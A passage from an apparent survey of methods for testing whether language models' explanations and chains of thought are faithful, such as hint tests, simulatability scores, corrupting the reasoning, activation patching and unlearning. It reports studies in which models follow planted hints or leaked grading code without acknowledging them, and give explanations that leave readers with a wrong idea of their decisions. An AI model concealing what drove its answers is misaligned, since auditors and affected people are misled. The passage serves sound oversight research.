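In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights and found a much higher acknowledgement rate for R1, 74.8%. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit wording of the hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to R1. Young also found in a companion study that the choice of classifier alone can change such rates. Harmful hints had the opposite effect as well. Across the 12 models, hints about unauthorised access had the highest acknowledgement rate, 79.4%, while references to the model's own supposed earlier answer had the lowest, 35.5%.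 Young's unauthorised-access hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made it harder to leave out.

The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and never in its final answers. If the bank's model behaved like this, an auditor who read the reasoning would learn about the senior colleague's note, but an applicant who saw only the final explanation would not.

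*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test on the grounds that an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Another objection is that the test stops working as models improve, because it relies on them following hints they should ignore. If the bank's model learned to ignore notes from colleagues, the test would have no switched answers to score, even if the model still used the postcode. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness, because its recent models no longer regularly misbehaved in the way the test needed.

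*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows that this was too pessimistic, because the test still works even though some hints have lost their effect. All 30 models tested still followed some incorrect hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped following a user's opinion, but it still chose a wrong option marked with a black square 24% of the time, and leaked grading code influenced it even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

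The same study found that models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap was misleading, because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without any help. The gap was still 19 points after the author removed questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly on its own. Tests that use only incorrect hints may therefore overstate how faithful models are when the hint is correct.

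There are two reasons to be cautious about the Redwood results. Many of the newer models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned. The author also could not reproduce the Anthropic study's figures for R1, which followed incorrect hints far less often than the study had reported and looked far more faithful. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference in faithfulness, since using an older model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge gave a rate close to the published one.

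### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim discussed the idea in 2017, and *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to prose explanations.

In the simplest version, an observer sees the question and the explanation and guesses what the model answered. But explanations often reveal the answer. Anyone who reads "The debts are too high for the income" can tell that the model refused the loan without looking at the form, even if the debts had no effect on the decision. Hase and colleagues estimated that even human-written explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another.

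Their solution was to measure how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy, separately for explanations that give away the answer and those that do not:

LAS = ½ (gain when the explanation gives away the answer + gain when it does not),

where each gain is the accuracy with the question and explanation minus the accuracy with the question alone. If the gains are 20 and 4 percentage points, the leakage-adjusted score is 12, however many explanations fall into each group. This stops the explanations that give away the answer from dominating the score just because there are more of them. However, part of the 20-point gain may still come from giving the answer away.

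Testing an explanation on a different question avoids the problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, had people read an explanation and infer how the model would answer related questions. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

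When an explanation implied an answer to a related yes/no question, people's inferences matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. The accuracy of these inferences was unrelated to how plausible the explanations were. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model defend answers it had not chosen, and the accuracy of people's inferences fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But the 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation.

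*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds that comparison, as does *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). An observer, in this case another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question. It predicts the model's answer to the related question once without the explanation and once with it. The Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

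Suppose the observer predicts the bank model's decisions on 100 altered applications. It gets 70 right without the explanations and 80 right with them. The NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means they removed all the errors, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. The score is a net figure, so the same 0.33 could result if the explanations corrected 15 predictions and spoiled 5 others.

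*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets covering health, business and ethics. Most of the related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Using real records largely avoids the odd inputs that random insertions create. Keeping the questions similar also avoids predictions that fail because the observer does not know what the model believes about some other fact.

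The explanations of all 18 models helped. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of added accuracy. The NSG also varied a lot by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but commercial models showed no clear trend with size. This only partly agrees with the 75-model comparison by Siegel and colleagues, in which larger models were consistently more faithful.

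Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five observer models to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question. Someone who read only the first explanation would reasonably expect the car to go straight both times.

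A gain in prediction doesn't necessarily show that a model has special access to its own reasoning. This was checked by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. The model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some extra information, but around nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from a model with no access to the reasoning behind the original answer.

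NSG addresses two of the objections to hint tests. First, an omission lowers the score only if it leads the observer to a wrong prediction. Second, the test should remain informative as models improve, because even a very good model ought to change its answer when relevant facts change. The score still depends on which related questions the researchers choose and, in the loan example, whether any of them change the postcode.

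### Do language models break the tests' assumptions?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that methods based on changing the input are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. They say these methods rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, and that language models violate all of them.

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even a single language model's answers vary from run to run. If the bank's model approves one in ten refused applications when someone resubmits them unchanged, a single approval after a change of postcode is weak evidence that the postcode affected the decision.

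Asking each question many times largely deals with random variation in a model's answers, which is why Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated the highest NSG an observer could achieve given this variation. The estimate was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, against an actual score of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, against 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

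Another problem is the assumption linking robustness to faithfulness, which is that similar decisions on similar inputs require similar reasoning. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a new decision after an experimenter adds "coastal" may have nothing to do with the coast. Experimenters can address this by measuring how often trivial edits change the answer. Chua and Evans did something like this, and found that answers changed about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the cue, compared with 10% to 30% when they added cues that worked. The bank could likewise compare changes of postcode with changes of spacing. If both changed the same number of decisions, the bank would have no evidence that the postcode itself mattered. The explanation about debts would still be doubtful, though, because a model whose decisions depend on spacing is not deciding on debts alone.

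The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, models may still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. But they concede that this can be evidence against an explanation. If a model's answer stays the same without the words its explanation identifies as important, the explanation is probably wrong.

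Interactions between features are a more serious problem for tests that change one feature at a time. Debts of £9,000 matter much more on an income of £24,000 than on one of £90,000, so the measured effect of the debts depends on the income in the original form. NSG is less affected, since its related questions can differ in two features at once and the observer does not have to treat their effects as separate.

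Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that artificial inputs may contain patterns that a model can detect, or may cause it to refuse to answer. This is a fair criticism of Matton and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions and then tested GPT-4o on them. Real records avoid the problem but are less flexible. To isolate the effect of the postcode, the bank's auditor would need pairs of applicants with the same income, debts and work history but different postcodes, and such pairs may be rare.

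## How do tests that change the reasoning or look inside the model measure faithfulness?

Some tests edit the model's reasoning text instead of the question, for instance by putting an error into a chain of thought, and check whether the answer changes. Others trace how the model processes the words it reads, or alter the model itself. These latter tests examine the process that produced the answer more directly, but they need more access to the model, and at least one has side effects that are easy to mistake for faithfulness.

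### Corrupting a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four ways to corrupt a chain of thought:

| Corruption | What the experimenter does | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the text short and asks for the answer | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there | The answer changes |
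| Filler | Replaces the whole text with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue from there | The answer stays the same |

Early answering checks whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished writing. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three made no difference. Adding a mistake checks whether the model uses what it has written. Changing the applicant's debts from £9,000 to £900 in the reasoning, for example, should make the model reconsider the refusal. Filler tests whether a chain of thought helps just by giving the model more time to compute. A model does some computation for every word it reads, so replacing the reasoning with dots provides the extra computation without the content.

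Paraphrasing the reasoning keeps its meaning, so a model that relies on that meaning should give the same answer. If the answer changes, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

The table follows the interpretation in Sun, Wang and colleagues' *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). Lanham and colleagues instead judged filler and paraphrasing by the model's accuracy over a set of questions. Dots did not raise accuracy and rewording hardly changed it, so they found no sign that the model was using its reasoning as a hidden workspace or a code. These results are useful for understanding a model, but they can't be used to grade a single explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* does grade single explanations, by replacing the reasoning with one set of three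 dots and counting it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

As with inserted words, a yes/no verdict misses changes too small to flip the answer, so Sun and colleagues use the model's probabilities:

score = P(original answer, given the original reasoning) − P(original answer, given the corrupted reasoning).

Suppose the bank's model writes, "The applicant earns £24,000. The debts are £9,000. Debts above a third of income are too high. The loan should be refused." After this text, it gives refusal a probability of 0.90. The four corruptions might produce these results:

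| Corruption | Probability of refusal | Decision | Yes/no verdict | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut after the first sentence | 0.60 | Refuse | Unfaithful | 0.30 |
| Debts changed to £900 | 0.20 | Approve | Faithful | 0.70 |
| Dots | 0.55 | Refuse | Unfaithful | 0.35 |
| First two sentences reworded | 0.88 | Refuse | Faithful | 0.02 |

By the yes/no verdicts, the same reasoning passes two tests and fails two. The drops give a more consistent picture, in which the model relies on its reasoning quite heavily but leans towards refusal without it. (For paraphrasing, a small drop is the good result, so the score has to be reversed before anyone averages the four.)

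None of these tests would reveal that the postcode is missing from the reasoning, because the model still has the whole form as input. When dots replace the reasoning, the model still gives refusal a probability of 0.55, and the test can't show whether that comes from the debts or the address on the form.

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. For early answering, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence and plotted how often the model already gave its final answer. The area above this curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows the longer the model takes to settle. They calculated a similar area for added mistakes. These are the results for four of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

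| Questions | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the experimenters introduced a mistake by changing the 24% to 20%, the model was clearly using its written working, because it calculated 6%, found that this was not an option and chose 4.67%.

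The model's reliance on its reasoning did not depend on whether the reasoning improved its accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on it more there than in any other question set except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning with no effect on the answer is not necessarily unfaithful, since it may still correctly describe how the model reached the answer (explanatory faithfulness).

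### Reliance on reasoning and accuracy

As a shortcut for comparing models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues asked each question with and without a chain of thought and took matching answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On six of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

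Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of publicly available models. They found a similar pattern in some of them, but they also found a flaw in the comparison. The smallest Pythia model looked completely unfaithful because it gave the same answer with and without reasoning to each of 500 easy science questions. But it was mostly choosing the same letter each time, and its accuracy was 23%, about what guessing would achieve.

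Their correction was to shuffle the answer options, ask again without reasoning and see how often the model chose the same letter:

corrected unfaithfulness = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) / (share of letters that match after shuffling).

A model that always chooses A scores 1 / 1 = 1. Suppose a capable model gives matching answers 90% of the time, but chooses the same letter only 25% of the time after the shuffle, because the right answer has usually moved. It scores 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. Small models therefore no longer look less faithful than large ones.

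However, across models and question sets, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected scores, compared with 2.5% in the original ones, and more accurate models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate at which reasoning changes answers is not a good measure of faithfulness.

Part of this link is arithmetic. Llama 2 70B got about 92% of the easy science questions right both with and without reasoning. Its two sets of answers therefore had to match on at least 84% of the questions, so it would have looked unfaithful however it reasoned. The correction adds to the effect, because an accurate model has to pick a different letter when the correct option moves. So the 74% figure is less surprising than it looks, but the arithmetic supports the main objection, that the shortcut can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that doesn't need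 to write it down.

The same objection applies to the early answering and filler tests, which also check whether a model can reach its answer without the full text. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may store the knowledge from their reasoning steps in their parameters and use it without writing the steps out. The written reasoning would then be accurate but unnecessary for reaching the answer.

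Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found the opposite link with accuracy. They compared automatic tests with people's judgements of which chains of thought were unfaithful. Of the chains judged unfaithful, 69% had led to wrong answers. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the metrics designed to detect unfaithfulness scored higher, although an LLM judge scored 0.782. The link may partly reflect how people judge reasoning, since they may be quicker to call it unfaithful when it ends in a mistake.

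### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, a metric introduced by Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, doesn't corrupt the reasoning. It measures which words in the question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation, then compares the two patterns:

1. Hide many different combinations of words in the question and record the probability of the answer each time. A word's average effect on that probability is its Shapley value, φ.
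2. Turn the values into shares by dividing each one by the sum of their sizes: share of word j = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|. A negative share means that the word made the answer less likely.
3. Repeat both steps for every word in the explanation and average the results. This gives each word in the question a share of the influence on the explanation.
4. Calculate the cosine between the two lists of shares. The score is 1 if the patterns are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

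For the loan, with the form reduced to three items, the shares might be:

| Item on the form | Influence on the decision | Influence on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Debts | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Postcode | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The CC-SHAP score is 0.58. The auditor could also see from the shares that the postcode is to blame for the mismatch.

The calculation is slow. A form of 60 words has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, or more than a billion billion, so the program samples 121 of them instead. Even with sampling, Parcalabescu and Frank needed about four minutes per example, while a basic hint test only runs the model twice. Sun and colleagues found that CC-SHAP required too much computation to use in training models to be more faithful. It also requires access to the model's probabilities. But it works on both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought, doesn't require anyone to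 interpret the explanation, and gives very similar scores from one run to the next.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks. Scores were low, with averages from −0.11 to 0.18 for post-hoc explanations of sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with extra training for conversation usually scored higher than the originals, but the Falcon models showed no clear trend. On the task of spotting the sentence that defies common sense, GPT-2, an old model whose answers were no better than guesses, had the highest score for chains of thought (0.35).

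That last result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning. A more basic limitation is that CC-SHAP measures what influenced the explanation's wording, not what the wording means. Suppose the postcode leads the model both to refuse the loan and to write that the debts are too high. The two patterns would match and the score would be high, although the explanation never mentions the postcode. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness.

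### Activation patching

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In activation patching, researchers copy some of the activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activations carried information that the model was using.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) applies this to chains of thought. The model answers a question once with its reasoning and once without. The experimenters then repeat the run with reasoning, but replace the activations at the reasoning words with ones from the run without it. They measure the effect as

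drop = log P(answer) − log P(answer after patching),

and count any negative result as 0. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen words elsewhere in the text. Suppose that patching the reasoning cuts the probability of refusing the loan from 0.90 to 0.45, while patching random words cuts it only to 0.85. The drops are 0.69 and 0.06. Almost all of the effect then comes from the reasoning itself, not from the disturbance of patching.

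A fall in probability still doesn't show that the model used the reasoning in the way it describes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter condition by requiring the patch to push the model to a particular answer chosen in advance. In the TV problem, for example, experimenters could patch in activations that stand for 52% instead of 24%. A model that multiplies this figure by 30% should then choose 15.6%, which was one of the options, while a model that the patch had merely disrupted might choose any of them.

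Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use patching to judge post-hoc explanations. Like CC-SHAP, their metric, Causal Faithfulness, compares what caused the answer with what caused the explanation, but it traces the causes through the model's activations. They designed it to avoid the unnatural inputs that can distort tests based on altered text. CC-SHAP still produces such inputs because it hides words in the text.

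Yeo and colleagues tested models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Those with alignment tuning, which is extra training to make a model helpful and well behaved, tended to give more faithful and more plausible explanations. This is consistent with the higher CC-SHAP scores of some conversational models, but the two findings aren't fully independent, because Causal Faithfulness and CC-SHAP both compare patterns of influence and neither checks the explanation's content. Causal Faithfulness also takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate run for every word at every layer, or 2,400 runs for a 60-word form and a model with 40 layers.

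### Unlearning a reasoning step

When researchers delete a sentence from a chain of thought, the knowledge it expressed remains in the model, which may use it to fill the gap. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the knowledge from the model's parameters. They call this a test of parametric faithfulness and distinguish it from contextual faithfulness, which researchers test by changing the text that the model reads.

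The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question with and without a chain of thought, and keep only the questions where the answers match.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
3. For each sentence, retrain a copy of the model so that the sentence's main words become less likely. Part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on other sentences the same.
4. Check that the retraining worked and did no wider damage.
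5. Ask the retrained copy the original question without a chain of thought. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

In the loan example, the experimenters might make the model unlearn that debts above a third of income are too high. If it then approves the application, it was probably using that rule, even when it answered without writing the rule down. A continuous version of the test measures how far the probability of the original answer falls after the model unlearns each sentence.

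The questions left after the first step are exactly those that Lanham and colleagues' shortcut counts as evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Tutek and colleagues still judged between 22% and 71% of the chains of thought faithful in tests of four fairly small models on four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers than adding a mistake did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. When both the direct answer and the answer with reasoning changed, the model's new reasoning usually argued for a different option too.

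The unlearning also seemed to cause little unintended damage. The retrained models did about as well as before on a general knowledge exam and gave the same answers to at least 94.8% of other questions from the same set. Tutek and colleagues regard their scores as minimums, because a faithful chain of thought can fail the test if the unlearning doesn't work or if the model can reach the same answer another way.

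However, the test can only remove knowledge that the chain of thought states. As Sun and colleagues note, it misses anything that shaped the reasoning but was not written down, as might happen with the postcode.

### Controls for the side effects of unlearning

Tutek and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly a model unlearned the sentences, the more often its answers changed (a correlation of 0.935). They took this as evidence that the reasoning was generally faithful. But heavier retraining might change more answers simply because it disturbs the model more.

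Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested this with two controls in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question's reasoning. In the other, it unlearned the relevant sentence with its words in random order, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. If the original test measures only the loss of relevant knowledge, unlearning the irrelevant sentence should change almost no answers.

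For Llama 3 8B, the share of chains of thought that counted as faithful was:

| Questions | Actual sentence | Irrelevant sentence | Scrambled sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.6% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.1% | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Sports | 26.9% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| StrategyQA (general reasoning) | 34.4% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| Average | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |

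Unlearning an irrelevant sentence therefore produced about three-fifths of the original score. In one case, the model correctly chose eyeglasses as the object that refracts light. Its answer changed after it unlearned that eyeglasses refract light, as expected, but also after it unlearned a sentence about things taking decades to decompose.

The test's scoring rule probably contributes to this. A chain of thought passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so a longer chain has more chances to pass by accident. If unlearning each sentence had an independent 5% chance of accidentally changing the answer, a chain of four sentences would pass 19% of the time and a chain of ten 40% of the time. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of sentences, both in the original test and in the controls.

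Subtracting 22.1% from 36.3% leaves 14.2%, but this may understate how much of the reasoning was faithful, because some answers may have changed for both accidental and genuine reasons. If the two kinds of change occur independently, the genuine share is about 18%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also warn that some sentences may disturb a model more than others, and that a model may work out what a scrambled sentence meant. In that case, the scrambled control could remove some of the relevant knowledge and make the original test look worse than it is. The irrelevant sentences don't have that problem, though, and their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the original scores are minimums.

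The gap between the original test and the controls was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same answer, so removing one piece of knowledge has less effect. If so, the test is least informative for the large models that a bank would probably use.

### What each test needs

Many organisations use a model through an online service that returns only text. The bank's auditor, using such a service, could change the postcode or plant a hint, but could not patch activations or make the model unlearn anything. Even the simple version of the corruption tests may be impossible, because the experimenter must give the model altered reasoning as if the model had written it, and not every service allows this.

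| Test | Access needed | Explanations it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a word or changing a fact | Answers and explanations | Both kinds |
| Correlational test of inserted words | Probabilities | Both kinds |
| Planting a hint | Answers and explanations | Both kinds, but mainly chains of thought |
| Predicting the model's answers | Answers and explanations | Both kinds |
| Comparing answers with and without reasoning | Answers | Chains of thought |
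| Four corruptions, yes/no version | Answers, and a way to edit the reasoning | Chains of thought |
| Four corruptions, continuous version | Probabilities, and a way to edit the reasoning | Chains of thought |
| CC-SHAP | Probabilities | Both kinds |
| Patching the reasoning | Weights (the model's parameters) | Chains of thought |
| Causal Faithfulness | Weights | Post-hoc explanations |
| Unlearning a reasoning step | Weights, and the means to retrain the model | Chains of thought |

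## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust?

Researchers who test robustness make different changes and look for different things to stay the same. At least four tests go by the name of robustness or consistency. For the bank's loan model, they would look like this:

| Test | What the bank does | What counts as robust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Submits the same form again | The explanation gives the same reason |
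| Rewording | Rewrites the form without changing any facts | The explanation gives the same reason |
| Related questions | Submits a different but related application | The two explanations do not contradict each other |
| Robustness equivalence | Adds more and more noise to the form | The decision and the explanation break down at the same level of noise |

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it cites debts as the reason every time it is given the original form, however the bank words the form, it passes the first two. But it still fails the third if it refuses one applicant because "people who rent are a high risk" and approves another because "people who rent are a low risk".

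### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same form can produce different explanations. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 reduces the variation but does not always remove it.

Much of the variation is only in the wording. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models match clients with financial advisors and list the three facts about the client that mattered most. They then repeated the requests. When the model could phrase its reasons freely, the text in a given position on the list changed 92.9% of the time on average. When it had to pick its reasons from a fixed set, that fell to 23.5%. On a second task, rating the risk of messages sent to a chatbot, the figures were 85.8% and 24.0%.

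Even the lower figures may overstate how often the reasons changed. If a model swaps its first and second reasons, two of the three positions change although the reasons are the same. The fixed list may also have steered the models towards certain answers. But the comparison shows that a test of prose explanations has to distinguish new reasons from reworded ones.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found that language models' justifications can differ in more than wording when the same check is repeated. Four models checked performance reviews and career statements against rules such as a 200-word limit, repeating each check many times at temperature 0. Each model's verdicts agreed across runs more than 99% of the time on average, but the share of runs that gave the most common justification ranged from about 19% to 99%, depending on the rule.

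Word limits had the lowest scores because the judges kept giving different counts. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. Both are under a 200-word limit, so the verdict follows from either, but at most one is correct. Scores were much higher when the judge only had to find a particular phrase. Some low scores on matters of style, such as 35% for whether a statement was "action-oriented", may partly reflect paraphrasing, since the method for grouping similar justifications was strict.

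The score also depends on the number of runs. For the word limit on performance reviews, it was 33% with 5 runs and 21% with 30. With 5 runs it cannot fall below 20%, because the most common justification appears in at least one of them.

As with tests of the decision, the bank should therefore resubmit the unchanged form many times before it tries a rewording.

### When should an explanation change?

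Rewording a question often changes a model's explanation even when its answer stays the same. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. When the prompt varied, the models often gave inconsistent explanations of the same prediction.

Explanations that disagree in this way can both be faithful, though some surveys treat stability as part of faithfulness. Suppose the bank moves the address from the bottom of the form to the top. The model refuses the loan both times, but its explanation cites the debts when the address is at the bottom and the area when the address is at the top. Both explanations may be accurate, because the model may have given the address more weight when it came first. In that case, citing the debts both times would have been more stable but less faithful.

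There are four possibilities:

| | The explanation stays the same | The explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's basis for deciding stays the same** | Both explanations may be faithful | At least one is unfaithful or incomplete |
| **The model's basis for deciding changes** | At least one is unfaithful or incomplete | Both explanations may be faithful |

So stable explanations are desirable only when the decision process is itself stable. The table uses the word "incomplete" because two different reasons don't have to conflict. "The debts are too high" and "the income is too low" could both be true of the same refusal, and a model that gives only one reason at a time might switch between them.

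A researcher who sees only the answers and explanations can't tell which row applies. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the decision process stayed the same, since the model can refuse the same loan for different reasons. And the process often isn't stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models' answers to individual questions fluctuated considerably under natural rewording, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right under each wording may not get the same 80 right. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can also affect the decision.

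The same problem arises when models report on their own state. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. The models could also use a tool described as clearing their "internal processing state", which did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. The ratings did not track progress on the task, but Szeider accepts that this doesn't show they were unfaithful, because the tool's description could have changed the internal state they reported.

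The bank can also measure separately what the loan model's decision depends on. It can change the postcode on both versions of the form and run each one many times. Suppose the new postcode cuts the probability of refusal by 5 percentage points when the address is at the bottom and by 40 points when it is at the top. The postcode then matters much more in the second version, and a faithful explanation should start to mention it. If the drop were 40 points in both versions, both explanations should mention the postcode. This takes more runs than comparing two explanations, but it lets the bank check whether the explanation should have changed.

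### Contradictory explanations

A model's explanations for different questions can contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the explain-first network from the earlier work on e-SNLI. For each explanation, their program generated statements that contradicted it, for instance by deleting the word "not". A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations, then generated a new sentence that might make the first network produce one of those statements.

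One example began with a sentence about a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence said that he was outside in the snow, the network labelled it as following from the first, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." But when the second sentence was "The guy is outside", the network labelled it a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The researchers started from 9,824 sentence pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. They checked 100 by hand and estimated that about 443 of the 540 came from realistic sentences. The program only counted exact matches with its list of contradictory statements, so it would have missed contradictions worded differently. But the researchers found no contradictions in three searches by hand, so a user might not come across them often.

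A contradiction between explanations shows that something has gone wrong, but the explanations may still be faithful. The researchers give the example of a model that answers two questions about a photo. Its first answer is that there is an animal "because there is a dog in the image", and its second is that there is no husky "because there is no dog in the image". The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question but not the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's image recognition.

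The e-SNLI network chose its label from the explanation alone, so when its explanations were contradictory, its decisions were flawed too. The bank's model might instead make sensible decisions about people who rent and then give contradictory reasons for those decisions.

### Robustness equivalence

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) asked whether the answer and the explanation were both stable or both unstable under noise. They did not require the explanation to stay the same. If noise changes one but not the other, the model probably doesn't produce them by closely connected processes.

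The researchers trained T5, a small model by present standards, to give an answer followed by an explanation. They then added random noise to the numbers that represent each word of the question and counted how many answers changed. They also measured the quality of the explanations by how much each one helped an observer, as in tests of simulatability. But the observers were other trained models, which had to find the correct answer rather than predict T5's.

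One question asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. When the variance of the noise was 15 or less, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation, although the wording varied. At 20, the answer was garbled and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the whole collection of questions, accuracy also fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the quality of the explanations was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that T5's answers and explanations were closely associated, both in this collection and in two others.

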